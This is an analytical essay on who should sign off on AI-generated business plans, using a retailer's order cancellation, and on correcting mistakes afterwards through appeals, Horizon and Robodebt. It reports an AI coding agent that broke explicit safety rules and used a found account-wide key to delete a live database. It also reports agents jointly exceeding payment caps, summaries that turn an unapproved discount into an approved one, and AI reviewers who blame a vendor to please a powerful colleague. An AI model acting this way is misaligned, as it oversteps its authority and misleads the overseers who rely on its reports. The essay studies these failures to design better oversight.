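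Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to ask how hard a person will work to check when an AI is also looking for the answer. Let E be the chance that the AI finds the best option for the company, and let β, between 0 and 1, measure how well that option suits the person. In a simple version of the model, the chance that the person learns enough to judge is

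1 − E if the AI holds the decision, and 1 − E × β if the person holds it.

With E at 0.8, someone who only backs up the AI learns enough about 20 per cent of plans. If the decision belongs to a warehouse manager whom the system's plans suit badly (β = 0.25), that manager learns enough about 80 per cent. But if it belongs to a purchasing manager whose bonus rises with every cancellation (β = 1), the figure is again 20 per cent. This is theory, without data on real managers, but it gives a reason not to give sign-off to people who gain from the plan.

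A system can also steer an attentive signer by choosing what she sees. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. For Ji, too, authority begins when the options are shaped, before any final decision. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior* (2026) offers some experimental support. It tested chatbots that presented one option as the status quo. In a budget decision, this framing raised the option's share of choices from 14 to 51 per cent, but it made no significant difference in a scenario about options with different levels of risk. So if the retailer's system presents "cancel the order" as the current plan and "keep the order" as a change to it, the director may lean towards cancelling without noticing why.

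The system may also rank people's interests in an order that nobody at the retailer chose. Park gave a small open model from Meta eight business decisions and asked it to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. The model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the hierarchy reversed afterwards. Much larger models may behave differently, and the scenarios were deliberately vague. A retailer could run the same test on its own system in an afternoon, and the director ought to know the result before she signs.

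### When every agent stays within its limit

The retailer's plan came from one system, but companies increasingly divide such work among several agents. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models in simulated company workflows. In one, five service agents dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, and the company capped the total per customer. No agent exceeded its own limit and nobody decided to spend the total, but together the agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, at least once with every model. Under stronger pressure to perform, they paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

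Some joint effects are differences between groups rather than totals. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes two equally creditworthy groups of loan applicants, one with thinner credit histories. Every part of the lending process treats applicants with the same estimated risk alike and passes its check on every decision. But the risk estimates are less certain for the group with thinner histories, so the groups' approval rates still differ, and someone would have to compare the groups to see the difference.

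Limits also disappear as agents pass work along. *MasDrift* (2026) calls this authorisation drift and tests for it in ordinary tasks with no attacker. At the retailer, the director might ask for a draft cancellation, but the agent that sends letters might be told only to cancel. In one *MasDrift* workflow, a finance manager said in a meeting that they were inclined to support an 18 per cent discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out the lack of approval, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. Across 150 runs of this workflow, 38 final emails misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

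### Four ways to organise sign-off

The retailer could have one accountable owner sign, require consent from every affected department, bring in an independent reviewer, or refer the plan to a standing committee. The earlier figures, with an average harm of 8,000 euros per plan, allow a rough comparison of the options' costs. The independent reviewer gets twice the reading time because they don't know the business.

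| Who signs | Average wait | Cost per plan | Share of wrong plans they must stop to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations director | 1 day | €1,640 | 21% |
| Three department heads, one after another | 3 days | €3,940 | 49% |
| Independent reviewer | 1 day | €1,790 | 22% |
| Committee of five that meets weekly | 3.5 days | €4,740 | 59% |

The operations director could sign as the one accountable owner, and everyone would then know whom to ask if the plan went wrong. She is above all three departments, so she gains nothing by moving a loss from one to another, but she still gains if the supplier bears it. On Monday morning she can see all three actions and the forecast behind them if somebody puts them in one file. She won't know that a forklift driver has already lost two shifts this month.

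**Consent from every affected department.** Each head knows things the director doesn't, and the warehouse head may well refuse the shift cuts. But all three would accept the forecast without checking it. Having the heads read the plan on the same day would avoid the waiting and lower the cost to 1,940 euros. The harder problem is that each signer has less reason to check the plan when responsibility is shared.

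Aghion and Tirole's model makes this precise for n signers who share the benefit equally. In a simple version, each one's chance x of learning enough to judge satisfies

(S ÷ n) × (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x

where S is the value of being informed. The left side shrinks as n grows, because each signer gets a smaller share of the benefit and someone else may already have found the answer. With S at 0.5, a single owner learns enough about half of the plans. Three signers each learn enough about 13 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them does is only 33 per cent. So three signatures can give less scrutiny than one.

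The result reverses when each signer can learn something with little effort but not much more by trying harder. If each of the three heads learns enough about 30 per cent of plans with almost no effort, at least one of them does so for about 66 per cent. The heads are therefore good sources for what they already know, such as who is short of shifts, but poor at checking a forecast that all of them share.

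Departments also have different interests. Aghion and Tirole expect such conflicts to make a veto more likely and to give each signer more reason to investigate, but in more collegial arrangements the subordinate may play the superiors off against one another. The rule also needs to specify whether every department must approve or any one can. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for checks on AI agents, distinguishes these two rules. Under an "any one" rule, the purchasing head could approve the shift cuts. Requiring consent from every department recreates inside one company the "many-hands problem" that *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes among the firms that develop and deploy agents, because after a bad cancellation each head can truthfully say that their own part was fine.

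**An independent reviewer**, such as someone from internal audit, has no stock target and can spend time on the forecast. The reviewer knows less about furniture and shifts, and is only independent if the plan's owner cannot affect their career. Ma and colleagues tested this with AI reviewers of an incident that the company had caused but a colleague blamed on an outside vendor. The reviewers publicly blamed the vendor in 1.7 per cent of runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20 per cent when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. A follow-up with 48 runs suggested that the power mattered rather than the title, though the difference could be chance. Human reviewers may react differently, but they have more to lose by contradicting a superior.

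The system should not choose its own reviewer either. In another of the workflows, agents picked who would review a contract, and in 149 of 240 runs they passed over the reviewer who had the relevant policy documents. A fixed rule for assigning reviewers avoids this. An independent reviewer makes it a little less clear who is responsible, because the director can point to the approval. It is clearer to let the reviewer stop a plan but keep the director answerable for any plan that goes ahead.

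A **standing committee** brings the most knowledge together and balances the departments' interests, but the supplier would keep buying timber until the committee met. The committee would have to stop 59 per cent of wrong plans to justify the wait, and no individual would have to defend its vote. These drawbacks matter less for rare, large decisions, such as closing a warehouse or dropping garden furniture altogether, where a week is a small part of the planning time. It also makes sense for a committee to set the rules for everyday plans.

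The director is the best person to sign a plan of this size. The department heads should have until that afternoon to add facts and raise objections, and the reviewer should step in when the director's own targets depend on the plan.

### How a system could notice that it crosses departments

None of this works unless the director receives the actions as a single plan. The simplest method uses the record, suggested earlier, of which forecast caused each action. When one forecast changes two departments' orders, rotas or deliveries, the software sends the director all the actions it caused. That would have caught the plan on Monday, but it would miss a cancellation that leaves the warehouse with nothing to unload and doesn't change the rota.

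To find such effects, the software has to work out what an action will do before taking it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes Sentinel, a tool that does this for data sharing. Sentinel keeps a map of people, documents and projects, applies the proposed action to a copy of the map, and checks the result against seven rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. On 600 test runs it judged 93 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for a filter that looked only at content. A retailer's version would link each order to the shifts that unload it and the deliveries that depend on it, but nobody seems to have tested one. Sentinel's map had 40 documents and 30 contacts. A retailer's would be vastly larger, and it still would not show how much timber the supplier had bought.

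Permissions could be part of the solution. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) add a layer to a company's existing access rules. It requires an agent to have a delegation from a person as well as permission to use a resource, and the delegation can only become narrower as agents pass it on. The retailer could require a delegation that names all three departments before any system acts on one forecast in all of them. A system could then no longer combine three separate permissions into a power that nobody granted. Ibrahim and Li prove that their layer leaves the existing rules intact and measure its speed on synthetic data, but they have not tried it in a working company.

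Software permissions also may not match who actually decides. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) describes at least five pictures a firm keeps of itself: its roles and informal influence, its business vocabulary, its written procedures, its software permissions, and the outside world. These can easily conflict. The retailer's procedure might require the warehouse to agree to large cancellations, while the software lets the system cancel anything and in practice everybody asks one long-serving buyer. Shariff proposes scoring the gap between documented and actual authority, and accepting the score only once business, technical and governance staff have each confirmed it. The planned pilot has not yet taken place. A retailer could already apply the idea more simply by referring to a person any action on which its sources of authority conflict.

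Adding rules from every department could block an action that no single policy would stop. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) combines the scores from several policies into one probability of a violation, equal to 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)… for policies with scores π₁, π₂ and so on. If ten policies each give a 5 per cent chance of a violation, the combined chance is about 40 per cent. The paper notes that tools for managing such interactions at scale do not yet exist.

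The best-tested remedies are narrow repairs to known faults. Ma and colleagues had one AI agent diagnose each failure, another change the workflow and a third review the change. Afterwards the original failures occurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all with one model. A separate audit of those runs produced 30 other findings, 14 of them different interaction risks. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose actions affect other people, found no safeguard shown to reliably stop an invalid authorisation from leading to consequential action.

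### What the signer has to see

A director with full power to refuse can still sign the wrong plan if her file is a summary of summaries. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, each summary differed from the previous one by 0.06 to 0.08 on their scale, which was within the tolerance. The total drift from the original documents was 0.19, enough to turn a referral into an approval. Longer summaries don't solve this, because each checker still compares its summary only with the previous one. Kurady and colleagues propose keeping the original file and working out the decision again from it. They have not tested this design, and it fails if the software deletes what it leaves out of the summaries.

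Links to the originals make a file much easier to check. Ma and colleagues asked the same model to audit 100 recorded workflows in two ways. When it had to follow a set format and cite the steps behind each finding, 80 of its 81 findings pointed to steps that an auditor could look up. When it reported in free text, only 42 of 87 did. For the retailer's plan, the director's file would need:

- the old and new forecasts, with links to the sales data and a record of how far past forecasts missed;
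- every action that follows from the forecast, including any that other agents have already taken;
- the expected loss for the supplier, the staff, the customers and the retailer, kept separate, with the source of each figure;
- the alternatives, such as cancelling a third of the order or waiting a week, with none marked as the default and at least one from a person;
- objections, and the questions that nobody has answered.

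The unanswered questions may be the most useful part of the file, because they give the director the kind of specific task that Li and Zhao recommend. The director must also be able to act on the file. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), real approval requires the ability to ask for further checks as well as the power to override. A director who can only click "approve" or "reject" cannot ask for the phone call that would settle the question.

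### Who speaks for suppliers and customers

When the warehouse and purchasing disagree, the director can decide between them, but nobody has that authority over both the retailer and its supplier. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that work for different people or organisations, starts from this problem. Independent parties need mutual agreement, a rule they accepted in advance, or an arbiter they both chose. The retailer and its supplier already have such a rule in their contract, which allows the cancellation. All four arrangements can therefore work as intended without anyone involved having to consider the supplier's 250,000 euros.

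The retailer could name an employee to argue the outsiders' case before the director signs. This advocate can read the confidential forecast, answer within the hour, and speak for 1,200 customers who each have about 50 euros at stake and would never write in. Park cites work by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole on why organisations might want advocates. Advocates present selective information, but competition between them limits this because the losing side can appeal. An advocate at the retailer would therefore need someone to appeal to, such as the independent reviewer. The job shouldn't go to the buyer who manages the supplier's account, because that buyer has the same stock target as the rest of purchasing.

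The weakness is that the retailer pays the advocate and the supplier can't replace them. The advocate also has to guess what the supplier knows. Asking the supplier directly, and giving it time to reply before the decision takes effect, brings in the facts about timber and other buyers. On the earlier figures, adding a two-day window to sign-off stopped 22.5 more wrong plans in every hundred and left everyone 500 euros better off per plan after counting the cost of waiting. An advocate who takes an hour, costs 150 euros and causes no extra delay would match that gain by stopping about eight more wrong plans in every hundred.

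Direct consultation is better for the supplier, which faces one large loss and has most of the evidence about it. An advocate is better for the customers, whose losses are small and scattered, and for the many cancellations too minor to justify a two-day wait. If a plan would hurt a supplier badly, the advocate should phone the supplier, and the director should have to answer the advocate's objections in writing before she signs.

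## Whether mistakes can be noticed and repaired afterwards

Even a well-informed director will let some wrong plans through. On the earlier figures, a manager's review combined with a two-day notice window stops 72.5 per cent of them, so more than a quarter still go ahead. Every position therefore needs a way to correct mistakes later, but people who would let checked systems act without asking anyone rely on it completely. Their view is defensible only if the people harmed find out that a decision caused their loss, can get someone with authority to review it, and recover what they lost.

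Real systems offer evidence for both views. Online platforms in the EU have reversed about two million of their own decisions a month, cheaply and without a lawyer. Britain and Australia, however, each spent years demanding money that people did not owe, and both are still paying for those mistakes.

### Finding out that a decision caused the loss

The furniture supplier will notice that it has lost the order, but the warehouse staff and customers may never connect their losses to a forecast.

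Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 documents published since 2020 to see how much the public can learn from them about AI agents. Forty-six were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher judged whether each document described a given function clearly, partly, unclearly or not at all.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
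|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| Effects on people other than the user | 30 | 15 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A way to undo or repair an effect | 2 | 38 |
| A route for challenging an action | 1 | 28 |

Nearly half of the documents clearly acknowledged that an agent could affect outsiders, but they rarely said how those people would find out or whether they had a right to complain. Only a paper on designing AI that people can contest described a clear way to challenge a decision, and that paper did not cover a working agent.

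Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents by hand, favouring detailed ones, and no second researcher checked the coding. A paper about an agent's programming skills is unlikely to describe a complaints procedure, and a company may put its procedure in its terms of service instead. We therefore can't infer from the study how many agents in use lack a route for complaints. The study does suggest that an outsider who looked for one would seldom find it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action an identifier that an affected person can quote without seeing the agent's full log. The retailer could print one reference number on the cancellation, the new rota and the delivery messages, so that a complaint about any of them could be traced to the same forecast.

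The retailer also has to notice its own mistakes, and a wrong cancellation can hide the evidence. Suppose it expects to sell 2,500 garden sets, cuts its order to match, and sells all 2,500. The forecast then looks perfect in its records, even if another 1,500 customers found the shelf empty. A retailer that relies on correcting mistakes later has to count missed sales too.

### How many people appeal, and what their success means

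The largest body of figures on appeals comes from social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons and a free way to complain to the platform. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that eight platforms filed 630 million of these statements of reasons with an EU database in the second half of 2025. TikTok made 91 per cent of its decisions fully automatically.

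Users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's compilation of the platforms' own reports, gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when platforms reversed 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. Rates for individual services ranged from 9.6 per cent at YouTube to 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN.

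Few people appeal, though. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in that half-year. Its transparency report counts 259 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its rules, while the EU database records 169 million. People complained about 6 to 9 per cent of these decisions, depending on which figure is right. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 per cent of the complaints.

A high success rate among so few appeals doesn't show how often the other decisions were wrong. Suppose users appeal 80 of 1,000 removals and win 37. If every user with a good case appealed, the platform was wrong 3.7 per cent of the time. If the 920 who didn't appeal had equally good cases, it was wrong 46 per cent of the time. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, which favours the lower figure, but some don't appeal because they are busy, don't expect to win or can't follow the form.

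A low success rate is also hard to interpret. YouTube may uphold few appeals because its original decisions were sound, or because the second review repeats the first one's mistakes. It also issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same half-year. These may have stopped many baseless complaints, or they may have discouraged people with valid ones.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), by three researchers at Meta, proves that successful appeals establish a minimum number of wrongful removals, regardless of who appeals. In its example, a platform promises that no more than 3 per cent of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, or 4.7 per cent. This shows that it broke its promise, without anyone examining the removals that nobody appealed. The conclusion fails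 only if more than 36 per cent of the reversals were something other than admitted mistakes, such as goodwill gestures. The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on real data.

The check can be done roughly for TikTok. Its reported precision (the share of removals that were right) was 97.6 per cent, which implies that 2.4 per cent were wrong. Its reversals come to about 7.1 million, or 2.8 per cent of the larger count of its actions. The two figures conflict slightly, but they would agree if one reversal in eight came from a complaint about something TikTok had left up, or from a decision made in an earlier period. This is why Agarwal and colleagues insist on matching each reversal to its original decision, which the published totals don't allow.

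Their floor also counts a reversal only if the second reviewer saw the same evidence as the first. The furniture supplier would mostly bring new evidence, such as orders from other shops, so the retailer's cancellation would not count as an error, although the supplier would have lost just as much. A company that tracked only admitted errors would miss mistakes caused by not asking the people affected.

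### What happens to people who take an appeal further

When a platform rejects a user's internal complaint, the user can go to an independent dispute body, but hardly anyone does. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and users took about 15,000 disputes to outside bodies, roughly one for every 1,800 rejections. Platforms lost 85.5 per cent of the disputes that reached a decision.

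That figure is a weaker measure of the platforms' judgment than it seems. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72 per cent of them, it found for the user by default because the platform had sent no content to review. When it did see the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59 per cent of the time.

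The record is worst for account suspensions, which can cut off someone's income. More than 5,000 eligible people asked the centre to review a suspension, but it received enough material to decide fewer than 150 of those cases. It overturned about a third of them. Most of the others either waited for a decision or received one in their favour, which the platform could ignore because the centre's rulings are not binding. The average decision took 65 days.

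These figures support correcting mistakes afterwards for the kind of decision they mostly cover. A platform that wrongly removes a photograph can restore it, and little is lost except the time it was down. The UK's draft rules on automated decisions rely on explanation and review afterwards, which makes similar sense for a refused loan that the lender can still grant. But more than nine in ten of TikTok's decisions went unchallenged, even though the law requires the platform to explain its decisions and let users complain for free. A retailer without these duties should expect fewer of its customers to complain.

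### The Post Office's accounting software

People accused because of errors in the Post Office's Horizon system learned of the accusations at once and disputed them, but lost because reviewers trusted the machine. Horizon was accounting software, made by Fujitsu, that the Post Office introduced around 1999 in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. It showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make them up. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction, according to Asian Trader's report on the public inquiry's findings.

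Many sub-postmasters said at the time that the figures were wrong. The inquiry found that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*). Employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office also knew of bugs in the version of the software that replaced the original in 2010. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it, and sub-postmasters had no access to the records that might have provided that reason.

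In 2019 the High Court ruled largely in favour of 555 sub-postmasters who had sued together. Most of their settlement of about £58 million went to legal costs and the firms that had funded the case. The government has since set up several further compensation schemes, and *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the process of claiming from them as slow and adversarial.

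The official *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) records payments of £1,666 million, almost £500 million of it paid in the previous eleven months. By the end of September the total was £1,731 million for over 14,000 people, an average of roughly £120,000, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Some people who settled may still not have received enough, so in November 2026 the government planned to open an independent review for those who had accepted fixed sums and thought them too low.

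The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers the human cost of the scandal and the compensation. At least 13 people are thought to have taken their own lives because of the scandal, and at least 59 more contemplated it (Scottish Legal News, *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*). Marriages broke down, and some parents who had spent their savings helping their children died before a court cleared their children (The Irish Times, *UK Post Office scandal report finds dozens contemplated suicide over their experiences*, 2025). The inquiry also found that a significant share of the sub-postmasters who died after it began had not received their full compensation (quoted in The Post Office Project, *Inquiry Report 1*, 2025).

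Compensation has therefore repaid many of the shortfalls and some of the lost earnings, and quashed convictions have restored people's legal innocence, but neither could give back the two decades they lost. A scheme for relatives is expected to start processing claims early in 2027. Finding people to hold responsible is taking even longer. Police are concentrating on 15 suspects, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, and the inquiry's final volume was still to come.

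### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme averaged people's income over time, as Michigan's fraud system did. From 2015 to 2019 it compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. When the two didn't match, it divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned every fortnight. People with uneven earnings then had to disprove the resulting debts, sometimes with years-old payslips.

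The government claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis and collected A$751 million. In July 2023, a royal commission condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

Robodebt continued even after some people had appealed and won. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The department didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court. It cancelled or recalculated those debts but kept sending out others like them. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so the next person to receive a demand had no way of knowing that someone else had successfully challenged a similar one. The scheme ran for another two and a half years, until the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

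Each successful appeal therefore repaired one mistake but left its cause in place. People who favour correcting mistakes afterwards expect organisations to learn from reversals, and the British regulator asks them to do so, but a department that saves money from a faulty rule has a reason not to look for the fault. The earlier suggestion that liability will make companies careful has the same weakness if they can settle each case quietly.

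The refunds went better than the appeals. From 2020 the government repaid the money and cancelled the outstanding debts without making people apply, whereas sub-postmasters had to prove their losses. Compensation for the distress was small at first. A class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million, less than A$300 a person on average. In September 2025, after the royal commission exposed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after receiving debt demands.

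Horizon and Robodebt are extreme cases, and they are well documented because they went so badly. Public inquiries do not examine mistakes that a company notices and pays for within days. The two cases are still relevant to the retailer because in each, the person who complained had to persuade the organisation that had made the mistake, using evidence that the organisation mostly held.

### A database that came back

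Repair went much faster at PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an AI programming agent was doing routine work in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and in nine seconds it had erased what turned out to be the live data.

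Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, said in a post reported by Information Age that the latest backups were in the same volume as the deleted data and that the newest copy the company could reach was three months old. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports that rental firms could not see recent reservations or customer records. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway, which hosted the data, had recovered it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the recovery was apparently complete.

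The deletion was not an internally valid decision, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and it broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. The hosting company's software accepted the command because the agent had found a digital key that gave access to the whole account. The PocketOS case is therefore evidence only about repair, not about decisions that pass every check. Crane knew within hours that something had gone badly wrong, but a retailer's system that cancels an order within its authority sets off no alarm.

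The data was recovered because Railway had kept a copy. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that the company stores backups in a separate place in case a data centre fails. Even so, a customer who came to collect a car that weekend may have found no record of the booking, and restoring the database on Monday would have been too late to help them.

Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but it ran commands sent directly by other software at once. Its remedy was to make those commands wait 48 hours too. This is closer to prior notice than to later correction, because the deletion can be stopped before it does harm. The delay also has almost no downside, because a database waiting for deletion harms nobody. The same delay on the supplier's order would be different, because the supplier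 would have to decide during those 48 hours whether to keep cutting timber.

### How much of the retailer's harm correction could reach

Someone has to complete every step to recover anything, so modest failure rates at each step combine into a larger overall one. Suppose the retailer promises to compensate anyone who shows that a wrong forecast cost them money. The percentages below are assumptions, though the 8 per cent for customers who claim is close to TikTok's rate of complaints.

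| Affected party | Loss | Learn that the forecast was the cause | Of those, claim | Share of the loss then paid | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | €250,000 | 80% | 90% | 70% | €126,000 |
| Staff | €30,000 | 30% | 30% | 80% | €2,160 |
| Customers | €60,000 | 50% | 8% | 100% | €2,400 |
| Total | €340,000 | | | | €130,560 |

With the promise, the retailer would pay about 38 per cent of what others lost. On the earlier figures, it has its own reason to choose sign-off once its share exceeds 31 per cent, so the promise would make it more careful. The promise would do little for anyone except the supplier. Staff would recover 7 per cent of their losses and customers 4 per cent. Without the promise, the supplier would recover nothing under the contract, and the retailer would pay about 1 per cent of the total.

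Paying people without waiting for them to claim would help most where the losses are small. Once the retailer knows that the forecast was wrong, it knows whose shifts it cut and whose deliveries it moved. If it paid staff 80 per cent of their losses and sent each of the 1,200 customers 50 euros, the total would rise to 210,000 euros, or 62 per cent. A flat payment gives some people more than they lost and too little to someone who missed a wedding, but it reaches those who would never have complained. Robodebt's refunds were also paid without people having to claim them.

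Later correction works well when the organisation still holds what it took, the loss doesn't grow in the meantime, and the mistake appears in its records. This is true of a removed post, a wrongly refused refund, and a deleted file with a separate copy. It is also true of most of the retailer's delivery changes, if the retailer pays without being asked. A financial loss that someone can prove is also fairly easy to repair, provided the payer accepts that it owes the money.

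Repairing mistakes afterwards works badly for losses that grow while people wait, such as unpaid rent. Someone accused of theft can also lose customers long before the accusation is withdrawn. Illness, a broken marriage or a death cannot be repaired, and the two inquiries show that wrong demands for money can lead to all of these. Small losses spread over many people can be repaired, but mostly are not, because hardly anyone claims.

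The supplier's loss lies in between. Prompt payment would cover most of it, since the timber and idle machines can be priced. But a small workshop that loses its main order may not survive a year of arguing over who was to blame. If it closes after four months, any compensation will go to its creditors, and its forty workers will have to look for other jobs.
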